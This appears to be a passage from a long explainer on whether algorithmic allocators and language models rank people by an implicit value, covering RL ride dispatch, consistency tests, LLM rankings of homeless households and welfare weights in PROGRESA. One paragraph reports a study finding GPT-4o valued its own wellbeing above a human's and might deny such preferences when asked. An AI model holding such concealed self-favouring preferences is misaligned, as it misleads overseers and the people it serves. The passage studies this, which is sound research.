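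These results are fairly weak evidence. The paper gives figures for 22 questions, and about one in 20 comparisons would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance even if the calls changed nothing. The treated group also included only women who picked up the phone, and pairing by index may not remove every difference between them and the controls. The control group received no calls, so the trial tests the effect of calling the selected women and cannot show whether another way of selecting them would have done as well.

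### Ride dispatch

Ride-hailing companies also allocate repeatedly, since sending a driver to one passenger determines where that driver will be for the next. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DiDi combines a learned value function with an ordinary solver. Reinforcement learning estimates how much a driver can expect to earn from a given place and time onwards. The solver uses those estimates in weighting each possible pair of driver and trip, then finds the best overall matching.

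In its simplest form, the weight is the fare plus the value of the place and time at which the trip ends, minus the value of the driver's current place and time. Suppose a trip pays 20 and ends in a suburb with a value of 35. For a driver at the airport, where the value is 60, the weight is 20 + 35 − 60 = −5. For a driver in a quiet street with a value of 40, it is 15, so the solver tends to send the second driver. According to the survey, the reliably measured gains from the learned values are around one percent, because the matching was already good. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes how Lyft has applied reinforcement learning to the same problem.

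Two drivers at the same corner at the same moment have the same value in this scheme. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (2022) describes one version in which the value depends only on location and another that also uses many contextual features. Whether such a function values people depends on its inputs. Weather and local demand describe the place, but if the inputs included a driver's acceptance rate, past earnings or hours worked, the function could learn different values for two drivers at the same corner. If they included a driver's identification number, it could learn a separate value for every driver. Including a rider's record of cancelled trips could similarly lead it to value riders differently. Location can also stand in for people, for instance if the same few drivers always wait in the same part of town.

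DiDi's researchers have also built a system that predicts behaviour and matches orders with drivers in one network. *An End-to-End Reinforcement Learning Based Approach* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this network, which generates pairs of orders and drivers directly instead of passing values to a separate solver. An investigator would therefore find no table of values between prediction and matching, but training may still lead the network to form a valuation internally.

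### Why a network might form a valuation without being asked to

The main argument that a network would learn to score people is that comparing them requires a common quantity. The 7,668 women in ARMMAN's index group make about 29 million pairs. Storing an answer for each pair would take an enormous amount of memory and would not help when a new woman enrolled. If the network instead computes one number per woman, it needs only 7,668 numbers, can place a newcomer immediately, and never ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A. Since training tends to favour solutions that also work for people outside the training data, it should favour something like this.

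Some training methods make the argument more precise. Engineers often add a bonus for randomness to the reward so that the network keeps trying different actions. *S²AC* (2024), a paper on one such method, shows that the best policy then chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), where α is the weight on the bonus. Suppose a network trained this way has one flat to give to Ana, Ben or Carla. The flat would raise their chances of being housed by 30, 50 and 40 percentage points respectively. With α = 0.1, the optimal probabilities are 9% for Ana, 67% for Ben and 24% for Carla. Taking the logarithms of these probabilities and multiplying by α recovers the differences between the three gains, so the numbers from which the network computes its probabilities contain the valuation.

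Only the differences between action values can be recovered from the probabilities, because adding the same amount to every value leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the overall value of a state can therefore be arbitrarily wrong without affecting the policy. Ben's number can be compared with Carla's but not with that of someone who applied in another month. The recovered differences are also exact only if the network is perfectly trained. If each action is a whole list of recipients, the values are for lists, and individuals may not have their own.

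### Why it might not

A network can make good decisions without learning most of the order. With 225 calls a week for 7,668 women, about 3% get a call in a given week, and the order among the rest doesn't affect that week's decisions. It matters somewhat more over time, because women lower in the order can get calls after those above them have had theirs, but only a fifth of the group received a call during the study. If the number of calls and the mix of women never change much, training does little to reward the network for distinguishing a woman in the middle of the order from one at the bottom.

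The network could also learn many local rules. One might select women early in pregnancy who missed last week's message, and another might select women who share a phone and have stopped listening. Neither rule requires a quantity that applies to everyone. If two women qualify under different rules and only one call is left, a fixed priority between the rules would settle who gets it. That priority is a crude ranking of groups, but it could earn nearly the full reward.

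Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that choosing the best action can be strictly easier than computing its value. They construct decision problems in which computing the optimal value amounts to computing the output of a logic circuit. A network with a fixed number of layers and a moderate width can represent the best policy for these problems but, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, cannot represent the value function. These problems are artificial, though, and a mother's expected benefit from a phone call is probably much easier to compute than the output of an arbitrary circuit. The proof refutes the claim that good decisions always require a represented value, but it does not show how often real allocation networks make decisions without one.

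### What theorems about capable agents prove

Several recent theorems concern what a capable agent must contain. The best known is in Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), *General agents contain world models*. It covers environments with a finite number of states that the agent can fully observe, with fixed probabilities of moving between them, and in which some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The agent must be able to pursue many different goals, each consisting of up to n steps or a choice between such sequences. Its chance of success must always be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices then determine each transition probability P to within

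√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If an agent always does as well as possible on goals of up to 51 steps, an observer can recover a probability of 50% to within 10 percentage points. The observer gives the agent goals that force a choice, such as achieving a result either at most six times in ten attempts or more than six times. The number at which the agent switches options shows how likely it considers the result.

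The theorem lets an outsider recover a model of how the world changes, which is not yet a valuation of anyone. But an outsider who recovered Meena's chances of listening with and without a call, and who knew the objective, could calculate her index of 0.40, which would be an implied valuation. Richens and colleagues state explicitly that their proof shows the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses that model, for example to plan.

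The conditions also rule out most allocation systems. An allocator usually has one objective instead of many, and when people leave a programme for good, the system no longer meets the requirement that every state can be reached again. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing about the transition probabilities can be recovered from an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the main theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment. The paper also relaxes the requirement on the range of goals, but the agent must still be a generalist.

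A related theorem by Richens and Everitt covers adaptation to changed circumstances rather than new goals. As *Math for AI safety* (2026) states it, an agent that stays close to optimal under every local change to its environment determines an approximate causal model of the parts that affect its reward. The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not alter those parts. This assumption could hold for a single match between an applicant and a flat, but not for weekly calls meant to change whether a mother listens.

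Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate exactly how much the policy of a single-objective agent reveals about its environment. With n states and m actions, learning the optimal policy gives an observer who knew nothing about the transition probabilities n log m bits of information about them. With two states and two actions, that is two bits, or one yes-or-no answer per state. This is just enough to write down the policy, and far too little to specify the probabilities needed to calculate an index. The paper makes no claim about the form this information takes inside the agent.

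*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) contains the results closest to the question of a represented valuation. It considers agents that bet on what will happen. If two histories call for opposite bets, both with a clear margin, an agent whose internal memory is the same after both must lose one of the bets. An agent that rarely loses must therefore distinguish such histories in its memory. For an allocator, this suggests that if one woman clearly should get a call and another clearly should not, a network that performs well has to register some difference between them, but not how large the difference is.

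Nayebi also proves that perfect bets at even odds can leave the underlying probabilities undetermined, because they show only whether each is above or below 50%. Having the agent compare the same event with lotteries at many different odds gives a more precise estimate. With K evenly spaced lotteries and no mistakes, the average squared error in the recovered probability is at most 1/(4K²). The typical error is therefore at most 50 percentage points with one lottery and 5 with ten.

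A shadow price plays much the same role in allocation as the odds do in these bets. If staff can always make about 225 calls a week, the price stays roughly constant, and the network can do well by learning which side of it each woman falls on. If the budget varies during training from a handful of calls to several thousand, with a different pool of women each time, the network has to rank women correctly at many prices, and its activations must carry enough information to do so. A network trained on widely varying budgets and pools is therefore more likely to represent a valuation. But none of these theorems requires that information to be one number per person. It could be spread over many features that the network combines differently for different decisions, and only experiments on the network's activations could distinguish these two possibilities.

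## Testing from choices whether one number per person explains them

An investigator who cannot look inside a network can still record whom it chooses and search for a behavioural valuation, a set of scores that reproduces those choices. A behavioural valuation can exist only if the choices satisfy transitivity and pool independence.

### The two conditions

*Transitivity* means that a system which chooses a over b and b over c also chooses a over c. Choices based on one number per person always have this property, so a single firm violation rules out every possible set of scores. An observer who has seen a choice between every two people needs to check only groups of three, because any longer loop of choices contains a loop of three. For example, if the system chooses a over b, b over c, c over d and d over a, then choosing c over a makes a loop of a, b and c, and choosing a over c makes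 a loop of a, c and d. If there are no loops of three, the number of people each person is chosen over is a score that reproduces every choice.

*Pool independence* means that the choice between two people does not depend on who else applies. Suppose a network has one flat to give. When only two people apply, it picks Ben over Carla and either of them over Ana. When all three apply, it picks Carla. The pairwise choices contain no loop, but no scores can explain why Carla beats Ben only when Ana also applies. The choice may still be sensible, as it was when C cared for D.

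Pool independence is the stricter of the two conditions. If a system's pairwise choices among three people form a loop, whoever it picks from all three would lose to one of the others if the third withdrew, so its choices also depend on the pool. But a system's choices can depend on the pool without forming a loop, as in the example of Ben, Carla and Ana. An observer who has seen only pairwise choices can therefore rule out a single score for decisions from larger pools, but cannot confirm one.

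### Scores behind choices that vary

A network that acts partly at random may pick Ben over Carla today and Carla over Ben tomorrow. The usual way to fit scores to such choices is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each person i a positive strength wᵢ and assumes that

probability of choosing i over j = wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ).

If Ben has a strength of 3, Carla 2 and Ana 1, Ben beats Carla 60% of the time, Carla beats Ana 67% of the time and Ben beats Ana 75% of the time. Only the ratios matter, so strengths of 300, 200 and 100 would give the same percentages.

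An observer can test the model by checking whether the odds multiply. Ben's odds against Carla are 3 to 2 and Carla's against Ana are 2 to 1, so Ben's odds against Ana should be 3 to 1. If Ben beat Ana only 55% of the time, rather than 75%, the order would still hold but the model would be wrong. The psychologist Duncan Luce extended the model to larger pools by making each person's chance proportional to their strength. With all three in the pool, Ben's chance is 50%, Carla's 33% and Ana's 17%. Ben is still one and a half times as likely to be picked as Carla, which is pool independence for choices that vary. A network trained perfectly with the randomness bonus described earlier would choose this way, with strengths of exp(Q/α).

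Random variation can also produce loops even when each person has a single score. If the network decides each of the three pairs once, the chance of Ben over Carla, Carla over Ana and Ana over Ben is 0.6 × 0.67 × 0.25, or 10%. The chance of the opposite loop is also 10%, so a loop appears one time in five. The two directions are equally likely whatever the strengths are. If one direction appears much more often than the other over many repetitions, Bradley–Terry strengths cannot explain the choices.

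### Counting circular triads

Three people ranked in a loop are a *circular triad*. In 1940 Kendall and Babington Smith used the number of circular triads to measure how reliable a judge is. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, apply their measure, the *coefficient of consistency*, to AI systems:

ζ = 1 − T / T_max.

T is the number of circular triads. T_max, the largest number possible with n people, is n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even. ζ is 1 when there are no circular triads and 0 when there are as many as possible.

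We can calculate T from each person's number of wins, without inspecting every group of three. In any group without a loop, exactly one person beats both of the others. Someone with s wins beats both members of s(s − 1)/2 pairs, so adding this up over everyone gives the number of groups without a loop. Subtracting that from the total number of groups gives T, the number of circular groups. In this invented example, a system has compared five applicants in all ten possible pairs.

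| Applicant | Chosen over | Wins | Pairs in which the applicant beats both people |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | W, X, Y | 3 | 3 |
| W | X, Y, Z | 3 | 3 |
| X | Y, Z | 2 | 1 |
| Y | Z | 1 | 0 |
| Z | V | 1 | 0 |

Five people form ten groups of three. The last column adds up to 7, so T = 10 − 7 = 3. Since T_max = 5 × 24/24 = 5, ζ = 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

All three loops involve the choice of Z over V. The order V, W, X, Y, Z reproduces the other nine choices, so reversing this one would raise ζ to 1. If the only choice against the order had been between neighbours, such as Y over X, there would have been no loops. The coefficient therefore depends on which choices go against the order as well as how many do.

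The interpretation of ζ also depends on the size of the pool. If a system decided every pair by tossing a coin, a quarter of the groups of three would be circular on average. The average ζ would then be 0.5 with five people but only about 0.01 with 325. A ζ of 0.4 therefore indicates less consistency than average coin tossing in a pool of five, but far more in a pool of 325.

A system with a high ζ may still rank people differently on another run. Pokharel and colleagues give the example of a method that draws a new random order on each run and uses it to answer every comparison. It scores a perfect 1, but its rankings on different runs are unrelated. To measure agreement between runs, they use *Kendall's τ*, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They also point out that ζ cannot detect a consistent bias. For example, a judge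 who always ranked people by race would score 1.

### Ranking homeless households with language models

*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) tested *large language models*, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text. The researchers were concerned that overstretched caseworkers might start asking such models whom to help first. They used two small models, one from Llama and one from DeepSeek, and questionnaires that homeless households in St. Louis had completed between 2021 and 2024. The models read the answers of two households and decided which should get transitional housing, a scarce long-term programme, and which should get a place in an emergency shelter.

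Comparing every pair of the 698 households would have taken about 243,000 decisions, so the researchers used a random 40% of the pairs. They combined the decisions using Rank Centrality, which simulates a walk from household to household that tends to move towards the winners of comparisons, and ranks households by how much time the walk spends at each. If the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and there are enough comparisons, this recovers each household's strength.

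The researchers ran the whole procedure twice with each model. The table gives *Spearman correlations*, which are 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The last two columns compare each run with the official VI-SPDAT scores.

| Group | Households | Llama: run 1 with run 2 | DeepSeek: run 1 with run 2 | Llama with official score | DeepSeek with official score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
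| Single adults | 325 | 0.25 | 0.48 | −0.18, −0.19 | 0.12, 0.07 |
| Families | 698 | 0.13 | 0.28 | −0.07, −0.20 | 0.22, 0.17 |
| Young people | 561 | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.15, −0.16 | 0.06, 0.04 |

Correlations with a second official score, which measures medical frailty, were between −0.03 and 0.16. The VI-SPDAT predicted harm poorly in Los Angeles, so disagreement with it is not necessarily a fault. The disagreement between runs is more serious, because it means the models had no stable ranking that could be right or wrong. Pokharel and colleagues also looked for the five questions that most influenced each ranking. At most two were the same in both runs, and the five often included questions the household had not answered.

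The rankings did not match caseworkers' decisions well either. Among single adults, a household that had received intensive help ranked above one that had not 69% of the time under the VI-SPDAT, 62% under Llama and 51% or 52% under DeepSeek. Chance would give 50%. For families and young people, every ranking, including the official ones, scored between 51% and 57%. Any ranking of need may fail to match many of these decisions, since who gets help also depends on which housing is vacant at the time.

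The researchers separately gave larger models, including GPT-4, ten pairs of households that 458 members of the public had judged in an earlier experiment. If the researchers gave no prediction of who would become homeless again, the models usually repeated their answer when they saw the same pair again. But they favoured the household at higher risk in some pairs and the one at lower risk in others, much as the public had. So a model can repeat its choices without following a simple principle such as "help those at greatest risk". Ten pairs are too few to tell whether some other score would explain the choices.

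The 2026 study reused the St. Louis records and added 500 emergency patients from a Boston hospital. Its three models had 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), far fewer than the leading models have. This time the models had to say which household was more likely to need homeless services again within two years and give a short reason. The researchers had revised the prompts repeatedly to make the answers more consistent.

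| Model | Families: ζ | Families: τ between runs | Patients: ζ | Patients: τ between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Qwen | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

The rankings were now far more stable. Both studies used the same Llama model, and the agreement between its two rankings of families rose from a Spearman correlation of 0.13 to a τ of 0.88. The two measures differ, but by too little to explain the change. Neither study isolates the cause, though the new question and the request for a reason are both plausible. If either is responsible, a ranking's stability depends on the prompt as well as the model, and an audit of the model under one prompt may not apply to an agency that uses another.

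Across all the groups of people, ζ was between about 0.79 and 0.93, so 2% to 5% of triads were circular. For Qwen's choices among the families, that implies nearly 3 million circular triads out of 56 million. No single score could reproduce every choice, though one might reproduce most. Pokharel and colleagues consider this a matter of fairness to the individual, because a person's place in the ranking depends partly on how the software happens to resolve contradictions.

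### What a constant rate of loops can show

Pokharel and colleagues also drew random subsets of each group, from a tenth of the people upwards, and found that the share of circular triads stayed roughly constant as the pool grew. They contrast this with a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which each person's score is a fixed step below that of the person ranked just above. In that version, the share falls in proportion to 1/n², where n is the number of people in the pool, because most groups of three in a large pool include people who are far apart on the scale. The order of those people is almost certain, so only near neighbours form loops. The researchers conclude that the models' inconsistency does not have the structure of this noisy single score.

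The result is weaker evidence against a single score than it seems. In a random subset, every group of three from the full pool has the same chance of being included, so the share of loops is the same on average as in the full pool, whether or not a score produced the choices. The assumption of fixed steps is also unrealistic for applicants. If twice as many people applied for housing in St. Louis, there would be about twice as many at each level of vulnerability, and the gap between the most and the least vulnerable would not double. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the share of loops would then stay constant too.

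Repeating the comparisons would be a better test. If noise around a single score causes the loops, they should mostly involve people with similar ranks and run in either direction equally often. If a loop between people far apart in the ranking keeps recurring in the same direction, something other than a noisy score is causing it.

Because the share is constant, ζ can be estimated from few comparisons. Pokharel and colleagues recommend starting with about 30 people, which takes 435 comparisons. If ζ is low, more comparisons will not help because the judgments conflict. If ζ is high but the rankings differ between runs, more comparisons may solve the problem.

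### Exchange rates between lives

Larger models have produced far fewer loops. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. In each question, the model had to choose which of two events it would prefer. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triads were circular. This figure is not directly comparable with those from St. Louis, because a kayak and an asteroid strike are much easier to rank than two homeless families.

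To fit a score, which they call a *utility*, Mazeika and colleagues used a relative of the Bradley–Terry model named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of each event x as a random quantity with an average μₓ and a spread σₓ. The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ converts the standardized gap into a probability using the normal distribution. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of one unit gives 84%. The researchers typically asked each question ten times and presented the options in both orders. They then checked how well the fitted utilities predicted choices that they had not used in the fit, and found that accuracy rose with the size of the model.

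They also applied the method to human lives. They fitted utilities to events in which N people from a given country are saved, for various values of N, and drew a curve through them:

U(N) = a ln N + b.

An *exchange rate* is the number of lives in one country that has the same utility as one life in another. Suppose that a is 1 for both countries and b is 2.3 higher for Japan than for the United States. One Japanese life would have the same utility as e^2.3, or about 10, American lives. If a were 0.5 for both countries and the gap in b stayed the same, the rate would be about 100. Small changes in the fitted curves can therefore produce large changes in the exchange rate.

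Mazeika and colleagues found that for OpenAI's GPT-4o, about 10 American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life, and about 10 Christian lives the same as one atheist life. The model's own wellbeing had a higher utility than that of a middle-class American. They note that the model may deny such preferences when asked directly. The choices don't show whether a higher utility reflects a larger expected benefit or a larger welfare weight, which makes each unit of benefit to that person count for more.

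The result can depend heavily on whether the question allows a neutral answer. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of countries with GPT-4o on two scales. On a four-point scale without a neutral option, the model again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose that option for every pair of countries. The unequal values may therefore only reflect how the model breaks ties when it has no neutral option.

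If two people apply for one flat, an allocation system has to choose between them, and a consistent tiebreaker would decide every close case the same way. A city could instead let the model output a tie and then draw lots. The same model could therefore produce a hierarchy in one system and equal chances in another.

### The same model in different contexts

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether their utilities changed when they varied the question's language, punctuation, wording and option labels, or put unrelated text before it. The utilities stayed highly correlated. But the events ranged so widely that the overall correlation could be high even if the order of similar events, such as lives saved in different countries, changed considerably.

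Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, changed the task around the question instead. They gave five models the same choices either on their own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and collected over 1.2 million decisions. Across 50 outcomes, the broad order of the categories held, but the order within them often changed. Exchange rates changed by a median factor of 2.47 between contexts, enough to turn a rate of 10 to 1 into about 25 to 1 or 4 to 1. Changing the context had a much larger effect than rewording the question or changing how randomly the model picks its words.

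The changes were also systematic. When the models compared 15 countries on questions such as which has "better vibes", all five moved towards the Global South when writing a video script and towards the Global North when given only the question. Averaging over contexts would hide this pattern. A city that always uses the same prompt might find a score that fits the model's choices well, then need a different score after rewriting the prompt. The first score would still describe how the model behaves with the original prompt.

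*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared the principles that models endorse with the choices they make in specific situations. The probability of following a given principle differed between the two by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some of these differences are not contradictions, though. One general question is whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and a later scenario involves sacrificing two, so someone with consistent values could answer yes to the first and no to the second. Another general question is whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, while in the scenario the model has to choose a partner itself.

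### Consistent order, inconsistent amounts

Choices can follow a consistent order while the amounts behind them conflict. Suppose a model rates hotel A as worth $30 more to a traveller than B, B as worth $20 more than C, and A as worth $40 more than C. All three comparisons fit the order A, B, C, but the first two imply that A is worth $50 more than C. A single value for each hotel can reproduce the differences only if they add up to zero around every loop, and here the loop from A to B to C and back to A adds up to $10.

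Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested this with six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They described a customer's preferences to each model and asked about flights, flats and hotel rooms. In some questions they asked for the most the customer would pay for a single item, and in others how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as attractive as another. They asked each question 15 times and averaged the answers so that random variation would not look like inconsistency.

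For every model, they rejected the hypothesis that one set of dollar values could account for all the answers. The difference between two separate valuations conflicted with the direct comparison in 42% to 88% of cases, depending on the model, and in 2% to 13% of cases the two methods clearly ranked the offers differently. The best-fitting values differed from the average answers by 2% to 6% of the price for flights and flats, and by 19% to 45% for hotels.

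These models were judging products on behalf of a customer, so the figures may not carry over to decisions about people. But an agency can also have a model either rate each applicant's file separately or compare files in pairs. Separate and joint ratings also gave different results in *Randomness, Not Representation*, where a model assessed cover letters that reflected different cultural values. The difference was clearly significant for three of the six cultural dimensions. An auditor who fits a score to pairwise comparisons should not assume that it predicts how the model would rate files one at a time.

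A system that houses one person at a time may need only a ranking. The amount of each benefit matters when a large family takes up the same space as two couples, because the system must then compare one benefit with the sum of two others. Exchange rates between lives also depend on amounts, so a low rate of loops is not enough to support them.

### Whether the scores predict other behaviour

A fitted utility is more informative if it also predicts what a model does in other situations. Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, without listing the options. The largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time. The fitted utilities therefore applied beyond the original question format, but only to another kind of choice.

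Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the scores also predict effort. They first repeated the fitting procedure with seven models, using choices about lives saved by country, lives saved by religion, animals saved and political policies. The utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices held back from the fit, and at least 88.9% for every model and topic. This replicated the earlier finding that language models make orderly choices.

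The researchers then had the models write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translate texts from Chinese. The prompt said that a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome if the work was selected as the best. Each model did every task twice, once for an outcome it had ranked high and once for one it had ranked low. Three other language models judged which text was better without seeing the promised outcomes.

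| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The result for high-ranked outcomes is indistinguishable from chance, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The other rows show that the models could produce better or worse work and that the judges could tell the difference. Larger gaps in utility did not improve the work, and neither did letting the models reason first on the essay task. The models did no better work with the prospect of saving 1,000 lives than in a competition with nothing at stake. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models, so the result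 may not hold for those models.

This gap between utility and behaviour is evidence against reading the scores as desires that drive everything a model does. It is less relevant to whether a score governs allocation, because an allocator's job is to make choices, not to write good essays. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. Advising on donations is much more like deciding who gets a flat than performing those tasks is.

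### What a good fit establishes

If a score predicts held-out choices accurately, the system behaves, within the conditions tested, much as if it were ranking people by that score. Even if no such number exists inside the system, an auditor can use the score to identify who is likely to lose and check whether those people have something in common, such as their race or postcode. But nearly all the studies of language models described here used pairs or single items, so they do not test pool independence. A city that has a model pick ten households from a list of fifty would need to test the model on such lists, removing some households and changing the number of places.

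Different sets of numbers can fit the same choices. If the system's choices never vary, they determine only the order of the numbers, so 100, 2 and 1 explain them as well as 3, 2 and 1. If the choices do vary, their frequencies also indicate how far apart the numbers are, but only under an assumption about the noise. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models assume different noise, so they can fit the same choices with different distances between the numbers.

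A system can use a short rule to rank applicants consistently, including new ones, without giving anyone a number. Suppose it favors veterans, breaks ties by favoring the older applicant, and breaks any remaining ties by favoring whoever has been homeless longer. Its choices never form a loop and don't depend on who else is in the pool, so an observer can always find scores that fit them. But the system only compares one fact at a time and never combines the facts into an overall value.

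Conversely, a network may represent a value for each person even if one number per person fits its choices badly. Suppose a network encodes values of 3 for Ben, 2 for Carla and 1 for Ana, but adds 2.5 to whoever comes first in the prompt. If the prompts list Ben before Carla, Carla before Ana, and Ana before Ben, the first person wins every time and the choices form a loop. Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders to remove such effects, and treat a model as indifferent if it always picks the first option. Averaging would make all three pairs look like ties here, although the network holds a different value for each person and uses it in every decision.

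## Separating expected benefit from how much a person counts

A system may rank someone first for a flat because the flat would help them more, or because the system gives them a higher *welfare weight*, so that each unit of their benefit counts for more. Scores that reproduce the system's choices, like those behind the exchange rates between lives, do not show which reason applies. The distinction matters because people can agree on who would gain most from a flat and still disagree about whose gains should count most.

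### What one choice implies

Among the five applicants for flats, A had a benefit of 9 and B a benefit of 7. A system that maximizes the sum of weight times benefit serves B before A only if

B's weight × 7 ≥ A's weight × 9.

B's weight must therefore be at least 9/7 of A's, or about 1.29 times A's. If the system serves A first, A's weight is at least 7/9 of B's. A could then count for up to 22% less than B and still come first, so being served first is not evidence of being favoured.

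We cannot infer the weights from a ranking if we don't know the benefits. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, give the example of a programme that puts poor households first. This could be because poor households count for more and gain as much as everyone else, or because they count the same and gain more. Poor households could even come first when rich households count for more, if the poor gain enough to outweigh the difference.

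Even if the investigator knows everyone's expected benefit, some set of weights will fit any ranking if each person can have a different weight. The investigator therefore has to assume that similar people share a weight. For example, suppose all veterans have one weight and all other applicants have another. The system serves a veteran with a benefit of 7 before a non-veteran with a benefit of 9, but serves that non-veteran before a veteran with a benefit of 6. A veteran's weight is then between 9/7 and 9/6 (about 1.29 and 1.5) times a non-veteran's. More comparisons can narrow this range.

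### Estimating the weights from a ranking

Björkegren and colleagues turn this reasoning into a statistical method. They first estimate how much each household gains, ideally using data from a randomized trial. They compare households that received the programme with households that did not, and allow the difference to vary with characteristics such as income and the number of children. The result is a predicted effect of the programme on each household for every outcome of interest.

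They then write the value of serving household i as

Sᵢ = ωᵢ × (α + β₁Δ₁ᵢ + β₂Δ₂ᵢ + β₃Δ₃ᵢ).

Each Δ is the predicted effect on one outcome, and each β is the value the policy places on that outcome. The constant α is the value of giving a household the programme regardless of its effects. The welfare weight ωᵢ is a product of factors, one for each characteristic that might affect the weight.

The last step is to find the weights that make the actual ranking most likely. The model fills the places in order, and the probability that household i takes the next place is exp(Sᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(S) over all households not yet placed. This is Luce's model of choice from larger pools, applied once for each place. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the whole ranking, and a computer searches for the values of ω, β and α that maximize it.

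The search has no unique answer unless some characteristics affect the gains but not the weights. Otherwise, the weights alone could explain the ranking, and every β could be zero. Björkegren and colleagues assume, for example, that the number of women aged 20 to 34 in a household can affect how much it gains but not how much it counts. If two households differ only in such characteristics, their order indicates how strongly the ranking responds to gains. Comparing households with similar gains but different incomes then indicates the weight on income.

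### The PROGRESA results

Björkegren and colleagues applied the method to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month, then about $20. Families had to attend school or medical appointments, and about 99% of those enrolled did. Administrators ranked households with a poverty score based on characteristics such as housing materials, occupation and indigenous language. They also created a trial by randomly assigning 320 villages to start in 1998 and 186 to start in 2000.

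On average, the programme raised monthly consumption per person by about 16% (0.149 in logarithms) and reduced sick days by 0.165 per young child. It had no clear effect on missed school days. Consumption rose more in indigenous households than in others.

The table covers 7,767 households with both a child under six and a child aged 6 to 16. The priority column shows how each characteristic affected a household's place in the ranking, ignoring gains. The last column shows the welfare weight after accounting for gains. All figures are natural logarithms, so zero means no effect, and the brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

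| Characteristic | Priority | Welfare weight |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 0.606 (0.581 to 0.634) | −0.174 (−0.225 to −0.042) |
| Income (logarithm) | −0.237 (−0.252 to −0.223) | −0.190 (−0.234 to −0.138) |
| Each household member | 0.116 (0.112 to 0.119) | 0.104 (0.082 to 0.118) |
| Each year of the head's age | −0.020 (−0.021 to −0.018) | −0.016 (−0.021 to −0.010) |
| Head finished middle school | −1.007 (−1.263 to −0.850) | −0.727 (−0.944 to −0.502) |

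Most of the welfare weights have the same sign as the priorities. A household's gains counted for about 12% less than those of an otherwise identical household with half the income. Indigenous households, however, ranked much higher than similar non-indigenous households, yet the ranking fits a welfare weight about 16% lower, with an interval from 4% to 20% lower.

A household with a lower weight can still rank higher if it would gain more from the programme. With α set to 1, the estimated β for log consumption is 6.07, and the other outcomes matter so little that they can be ignored here. Suppose the programme would raise a non-indigenous household's log consumption by 0.10. If its weight is 1, its value is 1 + 6.07 × 0.10 = 1.61. An otherwise similar indigenous household has a weight of 0.84. If its log consumption would rise by 0.20, its value is 0.84 × (1 + 6.07 × 0.20) = 1.86, so it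 ranks higher. It would rank higher with any gain above about 0.15.

If PROGRESA had given every household the same welfare weight and kept the same values for outcomes, the priority for indigenous households would have been 1.987 instead of 0.606. A planner who counted everyone equally would therefore have ranked them higher than the programme did, although someone who saw only the programme's ranking might have accused it of favouring them.

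Under the new poverty score that the government introduced in 2003, the weight on indigenous households was slightly positive, at 0.062 (0.005 to 0.196). This is close to the 0.065 that Björkegren and colleagues obtained by asking Mexican residents in 2023 how they would divide money between households.

The values for outcomes are less certain. The interval for consumption is 4.04 to 7.19, while the estimate for each missed school day is −0.48 (−1.33 to −0.03) and for each sick day −0.05 (−0.52 to 0.56). Families choose how to spend the cash, so these figures measure how much more the policy values an outcome than the families do. If the policy deferred entirely to families, all of these values would be zero, which is strongly inconsistent with the data.

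### When only the recipients are known

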